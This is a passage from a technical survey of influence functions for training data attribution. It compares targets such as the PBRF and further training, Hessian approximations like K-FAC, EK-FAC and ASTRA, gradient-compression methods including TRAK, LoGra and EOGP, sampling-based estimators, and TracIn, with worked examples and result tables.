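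Bae and colleagues also compared the estimated changes in test loss with three targets. The table shows the results for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. The first three columns are Pearson correlations, and the last is the rank correlation with the PBRF.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Warm-start retraining | PBRF | PBRF, ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
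| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Each comparison removed only 20 examples, so correlations between about −0.44 and 0.44 are not significantly different from zero at the 5% level. Most of the retraining results fall in that range. The −0.55 probably depends on a few extreme values, because the corresponding rank correlation is 0.01. Bae and colleagues also report a Pearson correlation of −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison. The data show little relation between the estimates and the retraining results, but not that the estimates tend to be reversed. The correlations with the PBRF are too high to be accidental, although LeNet's ranking is only moderately accurate.

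Seed noise may also contribute to the low correlations. Bae and colleagues limited it by using the same initial parameters and, for the original length of training, the same batch order. But small differences can still grow during training.

They then varied the settings for a multilayer perceptron. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five parts. Stronger damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so the estimate approximated its target more closely, but that target was further from the result of retraining. Removing more of the data sharply increased the linearization error. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relation with depth.

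### Further training as the target

Bae and colleagues also removed the effect of extra training without a special objective. They continued training twice from the same parameters, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference. For the line that stopped at 0.791, continued training reaches 1.643 with (3, 6) and 1 without it. The difference is −0.643, which is the exact effect on the finished line. In tests on four data sets, the estimates had Pearson correlations of 0.52 to 0.92 with this difference, and 0.05 to 0.44 with the result of a plain warm start. Their correlations with the PBRF were higher, at 0.85 to 0.98.

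Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose a similar difference as the standard for people who have only a finished model and its training data, as is common with models that anyone can download. They can't repeat the original training, but they can measure how sensitive the model is to each example in further training. Wei and colleagues average the difference over many random batch orders.

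Their derivation of the influence function needs neither a convex loss nor a model at a minimum. Write Δ for the estimated change in the parameters when training continues on all the data. The effect of removing example i is then approximately

(H + λI)⁻¹ [∇L(zᵢ; θ) + ∇²L(zᵢ; θ) Δ]

where I is the identity matrix. The usual formula omits the term with Δ, which is zero at a minimum. For the unfinished line, the usual formula without damping gives −0.777 for (3, 6). The full version gives −0.230, the same as the influence function for the finished line, because the extra term corrects the gradient for the training still to come.

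Wei and colleagues tested eight existing estimators on small networks trained on four tabular data sets, a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, and BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of film review sentences labelled positive or negative. They removed 50 or 100 training examples one at a time for most data sets and averaged over 100 batch orders. They measured agreement with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional.

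The simplest estimator, the dot product of the two gradients, agreed well with short further training on the tabular datasets, but the agreement declined as training continued. Removing an example changes the first step by that example's gradient, so the dot product works well at the start. As training continues, the parameters settle quickly in steep directions but keep moving in flat ones, and the dot product doesn't account for this difference. Most estimators that use the Hessian were steadier but never agreed as well as the dot product did at its best. On CIFAR-10 and SST-2, all the estimators agreed much less well with further training. These results are less favourable to influence functions than the PBRF results, perhaps because further training was not designed to match the formula.

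Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, give a reason to expect the accuracy of influence estimates to fade. If two training runs share a starting point and batches but have slightly different losses, each step multiplies the existing difference between them by 1 − ηc in a direction with curvature c, where η is the learning rate. Positive curvature shrinks the difference when η is small, but negative curvature makes it grow. The most negative curvature in their ResNet experiments was about −5. At a learning rate of 0.01, if that curvature stayed constant, the difference would grow by 5% per step and more than a hundredfold in 100 steps.

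A first-order approximation can't remain accurate once the two runs are far apart. Schioppa and colleagues proved an upper limit on how fast the runs diverge. In their experiments with BERT and ResNet models, influence predictions became less accurate over time even when they fixed every random choice. They conclude that influence functions can predict only a limited number of fine-tuning steps. Wei and colleagues did not see the Hessian-based estimates lose accuracy over the training lengths they tested. Averaging over 100 batch orders may have cancelled some of the divergence between individual runs.

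### A derivation from the distribution of trained models

Bae and colleagues gave up retraining as the target. Mlodozeniec and colleagues keep it, but consider the whole distribution of models that training can produce with different seeds. Their 2025 theorem follows a quantity r, the derivative of the parameters as the weight of example k falls. For gradient descent on all the data, r changes at each step by the rule

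rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH) rₜ + η ∇L(zₖ; θₜ)

If r stops changing, Hr must equal the example's gradient, so r = H⁻¹∇L(zₖ; θ), which is the influence function. For the point (3, 6) and a learning rate of 0.01, r is −0.36 after one step and −0.61 after four, then settles at −0.230.

The theorem extends this to random batches and losses with many minima, under six conditions:

1. The Hessian and the example's gradient are bounded and don't change abruptly as the parameters move.
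2. The learning rates shrink towards zero, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.
3. The parameters and r stay bounded during training.
4. At every local minimum, the example's gradient has no component in directions where the training loss is flat.
5. The curvatures at the minima are either zero or above some fixed positive value.
6. Near the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges uniformly, and fast enough that its total distance from the end point, added up over time, is finite.

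The run must also end at a local minimum. At a saddle point, where the loss curves down in some direction, we would expect r to grow without limit.

Under these conditions, r converges to the influence function plus a possible component in the flat directions. The influence function can't capture this component, which depends on the history of the run and may not converge. The component is always zero for linear and logistic regression. In tests with a small network on the concrete data, it had almost no effect on the predictions, and the correlation between r and the influence function reached about 90% late in training.

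This gives the estimate a meaning for an ensemble of models. If many models are trained with different seeds and each is shifted by its own influence estimate, the shifted models approximate the distribution that retraining without the example would produce. A second theorem models the trained parameters with a Boltzmann distribution, in which lower losses are more probable. As this distribution concentrates on the lowest loss, the influence shift brings it at least as close to the new distribution as any other smooth shift of the parameters, provided the change in the example's weight is small enough. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the example's loss is the same at all the global minima.

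Neither theorem requires convexity, but the conditions exclude much ordinary practice. The proof requires the parameters to converge, and people often stop training before they do. The result also concerns a small change in an example's weight, so estimating the effect of removing the example completely still involves a linearization error. In the experiments, influence functions predicted changes in the average output much better than changes in its variance. Only differentiating through the whole training run predicted the variance well.

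### Whether a new target rescues the method

Critics could object that these targets make influence functions look accurate only by abandoning the original goal. The objection is strongest against the PBRF, whose first-order approximation is the influence function by construction. A high correlation between the two therefore mainly shows that the linearization and solver errors are small. Wei and colleagues also describe the PBRF's objective as tailored to influence functions.

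Comparing influence estimates with the PBRF is still a real test, because the estimates could have failed to match it, and the match does get much worse when many examples are removed. Ordinary retraining is also an imperfect standard when it mixes an example's effect with the effect of longer training. Continuing training both with and without the example, and comparing the two models, removes the effect of longer training using only ordinary training. The estimates agree much better with this comparison, which suggests that they contain real information about the trained model.

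But the objection succeeds when someone wants to know what a model would have been like without certain data, because an example can be essential to what a network learned and still have almost no influence on it once training is over. In the example with A and B, the model predicts B correctly only because it trained on B. The PBRF nevertheless gives B no influence, because the model already fits B perfectly and nothing else in the data would make the model change.

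The same problem limits what influence functions can show about language models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) asked how a model's behaviour would change if a text were added to its training data. They studied models with up to 52 billion parameters and checked their estimates against the PBRF, but they did not test how well the PBRF represents the effects of actual training. They expected it to miss major changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits (groups of connected units that together perform a computation).

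Despite the change of target, influence functions remain useful for tasks that depend only on how the finished model responds to its data. One such task is finding wrong labels. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of the examples in a small MNIST training set, then ranked all the examples by their PBRF influence on their own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions worked similarly well. Another task is correcting wrong predictions. Schioppa and colleagues corrected them in text and image models with a few fine-tuning steps on influential examples, which keeps the change within the range where the estimates are reliable. The PBRF is also useful for comparing solvers and Hessian approximations, because measuring them against it excludes the gaps that would otherwise hide their errors.

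Influence estimates need to be compared with actual retraining before anyone uses them to predict the result of a deletion, pay data suppliers or choose data for a new model. Agreement with the PBRF is not enough evidence for these uses.

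## Replacing the Hessian and compressing the gradients

The classical formula uses the inverse Hessian and the gradient of every training example. For a large language model, neither fits in memory. Estimators therefore approximate the inverse, and many also store the gradients in heavily compressed form. Both steps make the estimates less accurate.

### The size of the problem

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so this layer's block has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries and takes up 1.1 petabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it would take about 5 × 10²¹ operations, or 55 days on a processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. A large language model can have hundreds of such layers.

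Fortunately, the formula doesn't require the inverse itself. For a query q, it requires only the product

x = (H + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(q; θ)

where λ is the damping. The influence of example i is then the dot product of x with that example's gradient, so a single x serves the whole training set.

### Iterative solvers

The vector x solves (H + λI)x = ∇L(q; θ). A program can multiply the Hessian by a vector without building the Hessian, in time comparable to computing a gradient. Iterative solvers use these products to improve an initial guess at x.

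The conjugate gradient method is a standard solver for large systems of this kind, but it struggles when each product comes from a small random batch instead of the full training data. Koh and Liang found it more efficient to use LiSSA, which does work with batches. Apart from a constant factor, its rule is

x ← x − α[(H + λI)x − ∇L(q; θ)]

where α is a step size. In a direction with curvature c, each step removes a share α(c + λ) of the remaining error. The step size has to be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress in flat directions slow. Suppose that two directions have curvatures of 50 and 1, with α = 0.01 and no damping. After 10 steps, 0.1% of the error remains in the steep direction and 90% in the flat one. Reducing the second figure to 5% takes about 300 steps. Curvatures in real networks vary much more widely, and LiSSA can take thousands of steps per query.

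*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping the solver after J steps is roughly equivalent to adding 1/(αJ) to the damping λ. In the example, stopping after 10 steps adds about 10. The exact inverse multiplies the flat part of the gradient by 1, while ten steps from x = 0 multiply it by 0.096 and adding 10 to λ would multiply it by 0.091. Someone who stops the solver early to save time may not realize how heavily damped the result is.

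### The Gauss–Newton matrix

LiSSA diverges if any direction has negative curvature that the damping doesn't cancel, and the Hessian of a neural network usually has such directions. Most estimators therefore replace it with the Gauss–Newton matrix, G. The Hessian is the sum of two parts:

H = Σ JᵢᵀBᵢJᵢ + Σ (slope of the loss in the output) × (curvature of the output)

Here Jᵢ contains the derivatives of the model's outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and Bᵢ is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. G keeps only the first part, which is the Hessian the model would have if its outputs were linear in the parameters. For the usual losses, G has no negative curvature. The second part is zero when the model fits every example perfectly, because the loss then has zero gradient with respect to the outputs.

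A network with two layers of one weight each, a and b, shows what this replacement discards. Its output is abx, and its only training example has x = 1 and a target of 4. The table gives the curvature of the squared error at a = b = 1.

| Matrix | Diagonal entries | Off-diagonal entries | Curvature when a and b rise together | Curvature when one rises and the other falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | 2 | −4 | −2 | 6 |
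| Gauss–Newton | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Gauss–Newton, one layer at a time | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The Gauss–Newton matrix replaces the negative curvature with a positive one. It has no curvature in the last direction, because raising a and lowering b by the same small amount barely changes the output. The matrix therefore cannot be inverted without damping. If the target were 1, the network would fit it perfectly and the first two rows would be identical.

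The approximation in the last row omits interactions between layers, so a program can invert one layer's block at a time. But the block for the 4,096 by 4,096 layer still has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

The gradient of a layer's weights has a simple structure. At one position in a text, it is the product δaᵀ, where a is the vector of the layer's inputs and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. For language models trained with the usual loss, the Gauss–Newton block is an average over products of such gradients, with the correct answers replaced by random draws from the model's own predictions:

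G = average of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (δδᵀ)

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other.

K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse devised in 2015 to speed up training, replaces the average of these products with the product of two averages:

G ≈ (average of aaᵀ) ⊗ (average of δδᵀ)

Each factor for the example layer is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so K-FAC stores 33.6 million numbers for the two factors, about 8 million times fewer than the full block contains. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the factors' inverses, so a program only has to invert the two small factors.

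K-FAC's approximation is exact if the input a and the gradient δ are independent. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and that half of the examples have a = 1 and δ = 3 while the other half have a = 3 and δ = 1. The true curvature is the average of a²δ², which is 9. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of a² by the average of δ². Both are 5, so it gets 25. An influence estimate that divides by 25 instead of 9 is 36% of the right size. If the large inputs and large gradients occurred in the same examples, K-FAC would still give 25, but the true curvature would be 41.

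EK-FAC corrects this kind of error. It keeps the directions (eigenvectors) that K-FAC's factors define, but replaces the curvature along each one with the average squared gradient in that direction. For the single weight, this average is 9. The correction requires one extra number per weight, or 16.8 million for the example layer, and damping adds λ to each of them. The directions can still be wrong, and EK-FAC leaves out any interaction between them.

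Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters, applying it only to the multilayer perceptron layers. In tests on smaller models, it matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did and was orders of magnitude faster.

### Which replacement costs the most accuracy

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) found that a more accurate approximation to the Hessian gave a higher LDS in nearly every case it tested. This was not guaranteed, because the classical formula already departs from retraining in neural networks, so a better inverse need not give better influence estimates. The paper compared five versions of the influence function, from the full Hessian down to K-FAC, on networks trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits. The networks were small enough to compute the exact Hessian, and each setting took about 5,000 retrainings.

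The table shows how much of the accuracy lost in going from the Hessian to K-FAC is due to each replacement, for networks with eight layers. Matrix error is how much the gradients differ from the originals after being multiplied by the approximate inverse and then by the exact Hessian.

| Replacement | Matrix error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Matrix error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
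|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Separating the layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Block to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

The size of the error in the matrix is a poor guide to how much replacing the Hessian will harm the influence estimates. After 10 epochs (passes through the training data), the networks still fitted the data poorly, and discarding the second part of the Hessian caused most of the loss in LDS, even though it added little error to the matrix. After 1,000 epochs, discarding that part hardly mattered. Separating the layers then caused the largest loss, although it contributed only 8% of the matrix error.

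The networks had only 16 units per layer, and Hong and colleagues ignored very small curvatures instead of using damping, so these shares may not hold for language models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), a study of GPT-2-type models, found no clear improvement from EK-FAC's correction over K-FAC. That study used compressed gradients and judged the methods by whether they found examples with a chosen property, rather than by the LDS.

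### Gradient similarity and the role of damping

The simplest replacement for the Hessian is the identity matrix, which treats all directions as equally curved. The estimate is then the dot product of the two gradients, or their cosine similarity if both are first scaled to length 1. Wei and colleagues found that this can work for short further training, but it often predicts the effects of retraining badly. *LoRIF* reports an LDS of 0.06 for the dot product on GPT-2 small, compared with 0.31 for a method that applies an inverse curvature matrix to the same compressed gradients.

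Damping moves an estimate between these two extremes. In a direction with curvature c, the damped inverse multiplies the gradient by 1/(c + λ). When λ is much smaller than the curvatures, this is close to the true inverse. When λ is much larger, the multiplier is about 1/λ in every direction, so the examples rank the same as they would by gradient similarity.

Suppose two directions have curvatures of 4 and 1, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Example A's gradient is (3, 1) and example B's is (1, 2). Without damping, A scores 3/4 + 1/1 = 1.75 and B scores 1/4 + 2/1 = 2.25, so B ranks first. With a damping of 10, A scores 0.31 and B scores 0.25, so A ranks first, as it does with the plain dot product. The order changes when the damping λ is 2.

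When Wang and colleagues discarded the flat directions from estimates for networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST, keeping only the directions of high curvature, the LDS fell sharply. Heavy damping and early stopping reduce the contribution of these flat directions, so both can make the estimates worse. However, too little damping increases the solver and linearization errors.

### More accurate inverses

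EK-FAC is fast, but more computing time doesn't make it more accurate. LiSSA gets closer to the damped Gauss–Newton answer with every step, but very slowly. Wang and colleagues combined them in a method called ASTRA. It multiplies each LiSSA step by the EK-FAC inverse:

x ← x − α(P + λI)⁻¹[(G + λI)x − ∇L(q; θ)]

where P is the EK-FAC approximation to G. If x starts at zero and α is 1, the first step gives the EK-FAC answer. Later steps correct it.

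The extra factor makes all directions converge at similar speeds. In the earlier example, the true curvatures were 50 and 1. If EK-FAC estimates them as 60 and 0.8 and α is 0.5, each step removes 42% of the error in the steep direction and 62% in the flat one. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost all settings tested, which covered tabular data, image classifiers and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Its LDS reached about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when the scores were averaged over several models trained with different seeds. The gain was largest for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where the LDS with averaging was 0.25 for EK-FAC and 0.6 for ASTRA. EK-FAC requires additional assumptions for ResNet-9's convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in an image.

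Averaging over models also helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC, probably because averaging reduces errors that vary between models, while EK-FAC's assumptions cause similar errors in all of them. These results show that part of the poor reputation of influence functions comes from inaccurate inverses. They don't yet show how much a better inverse would help on models with billions of parameters, where checking the LDS would require too many retrainings.

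### Storing the gradients

Even with an exact x, we still need its dot product with every training gradient. Recomputing the gradients for each new query takes a full pass over the training data. Grosse and colleagues reduced the work by handling dozens of queries in one pass and searching only texts that shared distinctive words with the query.

The alternative is to compute the gradients once and store them. At two bytes per number, one gradient of a model with a billion parameters takes up 2 gigabytes, and the gradients for a million documents take up 2 petabytes. Reducing each gradient to 8,192 numbers before storing it cuts the total to about 16 gigabytes.

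The simplest way to compress gradients is random projection, which multiplies each gradient by the same k × d matrix of random numbers, where d is the number of parameters and k is the number of values in the compressed gradient. With suitable scaling, the dot product of two projected gradients equals the original dot product on average. For gradients of length 1, the typical error is about 1/√k, or 0.011 when k is 8,192, so a true similarity of 0.30 will usually come out between 0.29 and 0.31. The same error makes some unrelated documents look similar. Among a million of them, the largest accidental similarity would be around 0.05, so only matches well above that level can be clearly distinguished from noise.

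*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a faster projection, which reorders the gradient, projects it once and then sums the numbers within equal-sized bins. This reduced each gradient from 42 million numbers (160 megabytes) to 65,000 (256 kilobytes).

### TRAK

Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, uses random projection to turn a neural network into a small regression problem. For a classifier, it works as follows.

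1. Take as the model's output the log odds of the correct label, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives to that label.
2. Approximate this output by a straight line in the parameters around their trained values. The network then becomes a logistic regression in which each example's features are the gradient of its output.
3. Project each gradient to k numbers. Call the result φᵢ for training example i and φ_q for the query, and let Φ be the matrix with one row for each training example.
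4. Compute the score of each example from the formula for leaving out one example in a regression: φ_qᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ).
5. Repeat this for several trained models and average the results. Then set the smallest scores to zero.

A positive score means that removing the example would lower the query's log odds, so the example helped. The matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian. With k = 8,192, it has 67 million entries and a computer can easily invert it. The full leave-one-out formula also includes weights in this matrix and a correction for leverage, but Park and colleagues dropped both because they made little difference in practice.

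In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) used the complete formula to work out how much error steps 2 to 4 introduce. They considered two extreme cases, one where the query is the training example whose influence is being estimated and one where it is independent of all the training data. The table gives the approximate size of the error for n examples and d parameters, where B is the length of the true parameter vector. It leaves out constants and small factors, and the entries for an unrelated query are upper limits.

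| Quantity | Query is the training example | Query is unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | B²/n | B/n |
| Error from the straight-line approximation | B²/n | B/n |
| Error from the leave-one-out formula | B²/n^(3/2) | B/n^(3/2) |
| Estimate after projection | (k/d) B²/n | √(k/d) B/n |

The error in the straight-line approximation can be as large as the influence itself, so the values and the exact order of examples with similar influence are unreliable. The error from the leave-one-out formula is negligible in comparison.

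With B = 100, the true influence in the matching case is about 100 times as large as in the unrelated case. The straight-line approximation changes both values in proportion to their size, so it roughly preserves this ratio. Projection shrinks the large influence more than the small one, which reduces the ratio from B to B√(k/d). Keeping one number for every 100 parameters lowers the ratio to 10, and keeping one for every 10,000 lowers it to 1, which makes the two cases indistinguishable. To keep them distinguishable, k has to be much larger than d/B².

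A simulation with 200 parameters showed the same pattern. Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of the values in the matching case by the 95th percentile in the unrelated case. A ratio above 1 means that the two groups barely overlap. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influences and 1.49 after the straight-line approximation, and the leave-one-out formula left it unchanged. Projecting the gradients to 150 numbers reduced the ratio to 1.42. With 50 numbers it was 0.89, and with 20 it was 0.42.

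The main theorems apply only when there are fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most large networks. They also assume that no direction is much flatter than the others. In real networks, a few directions often account for most of the variation in the gradients, which may be why TRAK can work with a much smaller k than the theory suggests.

### LoGra, TrackStar and smaller stores

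An ordinary random projection needs a matrix with 69 billion entries to reduce the example layer's 16.8 million gradient entries to 4,096 numbers. LoGra and TrackStar avoid this by projecting the layer's input a and output gradient δ separately, to 64 numbers each. The product of these two short vectors is a 64 × 64 matrix, which also contains 4,096 numbers. The two projection matrices together have only about 524,000 entries, and the program never has to build the full gradient.

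Both methods then estimate the curvature of each layer from the compressed gradients. LoGra uses the training gradients, while TrackStar uses both training and query gradients. TrackStar also scales every gradient to length 1, which prevents examples with unusually large gradients from dominating every ranking.

Larger projections are more accurate but need more storage. *LoRIF* approximates each 64 × 64 matrix as the product of a column and a row, which takes 128 numbers to store instead of 4,096, so it can start from a larger projection. It also keeps only the main directions of the curvature matrix. The table shows results for GPT-2 small with 232,585 training blocks and 487 queries.

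| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, recomputing the gradients | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoGra, large projection | 0.312 | 574.9 GiB | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar, large projection | 0.262 | 574.9 GiB | 241 seconds |
| *LoRIF*, most accurate | 0.343 | 511.0 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGra, small projection | 0.137 | 35.9 GiB | 16 seconds |
| *LoRIF*, smallest | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 3 seconds |

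The large LoGra projection keeps one number for every 64 weights, and its LDS is well below that of EK-FAC. The small projection keeps one number for every 1,024 weights, and its LDS is less than half that of the large projection. In the small setting, *LoRIF* matches LoGra's accuracy with about a ninth of the storage.

The paper also applies the method to Apertus-70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model, with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. It tests the method by training for one extra step on the highest-ranked examples and measuring how much the probability of the query rises. *LoRIF* scored 0.26% with 334 GiB of storage, and LoGra scored 0.18% with 1,815 GiB. This test is much weaker evidence than retraining because it only checks the immediate effect of a few examples.

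*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) introduces EOGP, a method that chooses the projection from the data instead of at random. EOGP first multiplies every gradient by (G + λI)^(−1/2), so that influence becomes an ordinary dot product between a training vector and a query vector. The paper proves that keeping the k directions along which these training vectors are largest on average gives the smallest average error when each training example is paired with its worst possible query of a fixed size. Finding these directions exactly takes too much computation for a large model, so EOGP searches for them among the main EK-FAC directions.

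It then stores only the sign of each number and one average size per layer. Suppose a training vector is (0.9, −1.1, 1.3, −0.7) and the query vector is (2, −1, 0, 1). The exact dot product is 2.2. The average size of the training values is 1.0, so the stored version is (1, −1, 1, −1) and gives 2.0. A sign takes one bit instead of 16, so the 16 kilobytes needed for 8,192 ordinary numbers can hold about 131,000 signs. In the paper's tests, the benefit of the additional directions outweighed the loss of precision.

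On GPT-2, EOGP with 96 kilobytes per example had a higher LDS than LoGra, *LoRIF* and another compression method with 1,536 kilobytes. With 384 kilobytes, its LDS came close to that of K-FAC with uncompressed gradients of 162 megabytes. For a language model with 32 billion parameters, one setting reduced each gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes. At 0.247 seconds per example, building a store of compressed gradients for a million examples would take nearly three days on one GPU.

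The results for models with 1 to 32 billion parameters measure agreement with EK-FAC, because retraining would have taken too much compute. On GPT-2, Heo and colleagues found that this agreement was closely related to the LDS, with a rank correlation of 0.95 when they compared only the top of each ranking. This supports using EK-FAC to compare compression methods, but it does not show that EK-FAC itself predicts retraining well at 32 billion parameters.

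### Using variation between models instead of an inverse

Another group of methods never computes the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹. Suppose we sample many sets of parameters with probability proportional to e^(−total loss). Near a minimum, the samples are approximately normally distributed with covariance matrix H⁻¹, so they spread widely in flat directions and hardly at all in steep ones. If the losses on a training example and on the query are nearly linear in the parameters over this range, their covariance across the samples is approximately the classical influence estimate.

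For the three-point line, θ has a mean of 1.643 and a variance of 1/28. The covariance between the loss on (3, 6) and the loss on the query (4, 4) is −4.36, compared with −4.72 from the first-order formula. The covariance includes the curvature of the two losses, which accounts for the small difference. It is also the exact rate at which the average query loss changes as the example's weight falls, even when the Hessian has no inverse.

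Kreer, Wu and colleagues apply this idea to neural networks in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025). They sample parameters near the trained model by taking gradient steps with added random noise, with a pull towards the trained values to keep the samples close. They report that the method matches the best classical influence functions and scales better with model size. It is most useful for a few targeted questions, because it doesn't require fitting a curvature matrix first. So far it has been applied to models of up to about 3 billion parameters and datasets of up to 50 million tokens. They list the choice of sampling settings as an open problem.

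Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, create the variation by fine-tuning K slightly perturbed copies of the model. For each copy, they draw a random subset of the training data and a random number ξᵢ between 0 and 1 for each example in it. They then minimize the average of

L(zᵢ; θ) − 2ξᵢ ∇L(zᵢ; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the original parameters. If every ξᵢ were 0.5, the second term would cancel the slope of the first at θ₀, and the model would have no reason to move. The random differences from 0.5 push each copy a short way in a different direction, and further where the curvature is low. The influence score is the covariance of the two losses across the copies, although Pan and colleagues used the correlation in their experiments because it worked better. The link to the classical formula assumes that the Hessian is close to the average product of the training gradients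 with themselves, which need not hold for a real network.

For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, Daunce had a higher LDS than TRAK and LoGra and was comparable to EK-FAC. Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 examples each. They then removed the examples each method ranked highest and retrained. On mathematics problems, accuracy consistently fell further with Daunce's rankings than with LoGra's. On an instruction-following test, LoGra did slightly better when they removed 5,000 examples, and Daunce did better when they removed more.

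A simplified version of Daunce works without access to the model's parameters. It fine-tunes the model on random subsets of the data and uses only the resulting losses, which makes it very similar to estimating influence by retraining on subsets. Pan and colleagues applied this version to OpenAI's GPT models through the company's fine-tuning service, but they presented only case studies and did not test the estimates by retraining.

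Sampling noise limits all of these methods. With K independent models, each example has K losses, which act much like a random projection to K numbers. The typical error in a correlation is again about 1/√K, so it is 0.1 with 100 models and reducing it to 0.01 would take 10,000 models.

### Comparing the costs

The table compares the methods, where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of parameters, k is the number of values in a stored gradient, and K is the number of sampled or fine-tuned models.

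| Method | Fixed cost | Cost per query | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | About d³ operations | One large matrix product and n gradients | d² numbers |
| LiSSA | None | Up to thousands of Hessian products and n gradients | Almost none |
| EK-FAC | Passes over a sample of the data to fit the factors | A few small matrix products per layer and n gradients | About 3 numbers per weight in a square layer |
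| ASTRA | Same as EK-FAC | EK-FAC plus up to a few hundred Hessian products | Same as EK-FAC |
| Gradient similarity | None | n gradients | Almost none |
| TRAK | n gradients for each trained model | n short dot products for each model | nk numbers for each model |
| LoGra and TrackStar | n gradients | n short dot products | nk numbers and a curvature matrix per layer |
| EOGP | EK-FAC, n gradients and the choice of directions | n short dot products | nk bits and shared matrices |
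| Bayesian influence functions | None | A sampling run that records the losses of all examples | nK losses |
| Daunce | K fine-tuning runs and nK losses | K losses | K models and nK losses |

Methods listed as needing n gradients per query can share one pass over the training data among all the queries in a batch. Building a store of compressed gradients also takes about one pass, so it saves little time for someone with a single batch. EK-FAC or ASTRA with uncompressed gradients would probably take them about as long and give more accurate estimates. A store saves time from the second batch onwards, when each new query takes seconds or minutes instead of another pass.

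## Following the training run with approximate updates

Classical influence functions describe a model that has reached the minimum of its training loss. Another family of estimators starts from the steps that training took and follows how one example's contribution to a step affects the rest of the run. These estimators also work for a run that stopped early, and they can account for the order of the data, changes in the learning rate and training in several stages. But they need records of the run, and following the later steps accurately takes a lot of computation.

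### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed an estimator called TracIn, which uses the same formula as the simple in-run Shapley value. Each step on example z adds

ηₜ ∇L(q; θₜ) · ∇L(z; θₜ)

to its score, which is the first-order estimate of how much that step lowers the query's loss. For a batch, TracIn divides each example's term by the batch size. In a test on MNIST, the predicted change in loss at each step had a Pearson correlation of 0.978 with the actual change.

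TracIn needs the parameters from every step. A cheaper version, TracInCP, uses only k saved checkpoints, at steps t₁ to tₖ:

score = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(q; θ_tᵢ) · ∇L(z; θ_tᵢ)

The checkpoint approximation assumes that training uses each example once between neighbouring checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. It also uses the gradients at the next checkpoint instead of those at the moment the example was used, which, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, can make the estimate less accurate. The choice of checkpoints also affects accuracy. On MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full TracIn scores better than the last one did, because the gradients are small once the loss has flattened out. Checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly worked better than evenly spaced ones.

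Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that TracIn, unlike most estimators, doesn't compare training sets; it keeps the training set fixed and divides the change in the query's loss over training among the examples. Duplicates that each lower the loss during training therefore both get credit, unlike with leave-one-out effects.

TracIn's drawback is that it ignores what happens after each step. A step on one example changes the parameters that all later steps start from, and those steps can reinforce its effect, cancel it or make it harmful.

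### SGD-influence

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, include these later effects. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which uses random batches. They imagine a second run with the same initial parameters and batches, but with the example's gradient left out of every update that would use it. The difference between the two runs' parameters is the example's SGD-influence.

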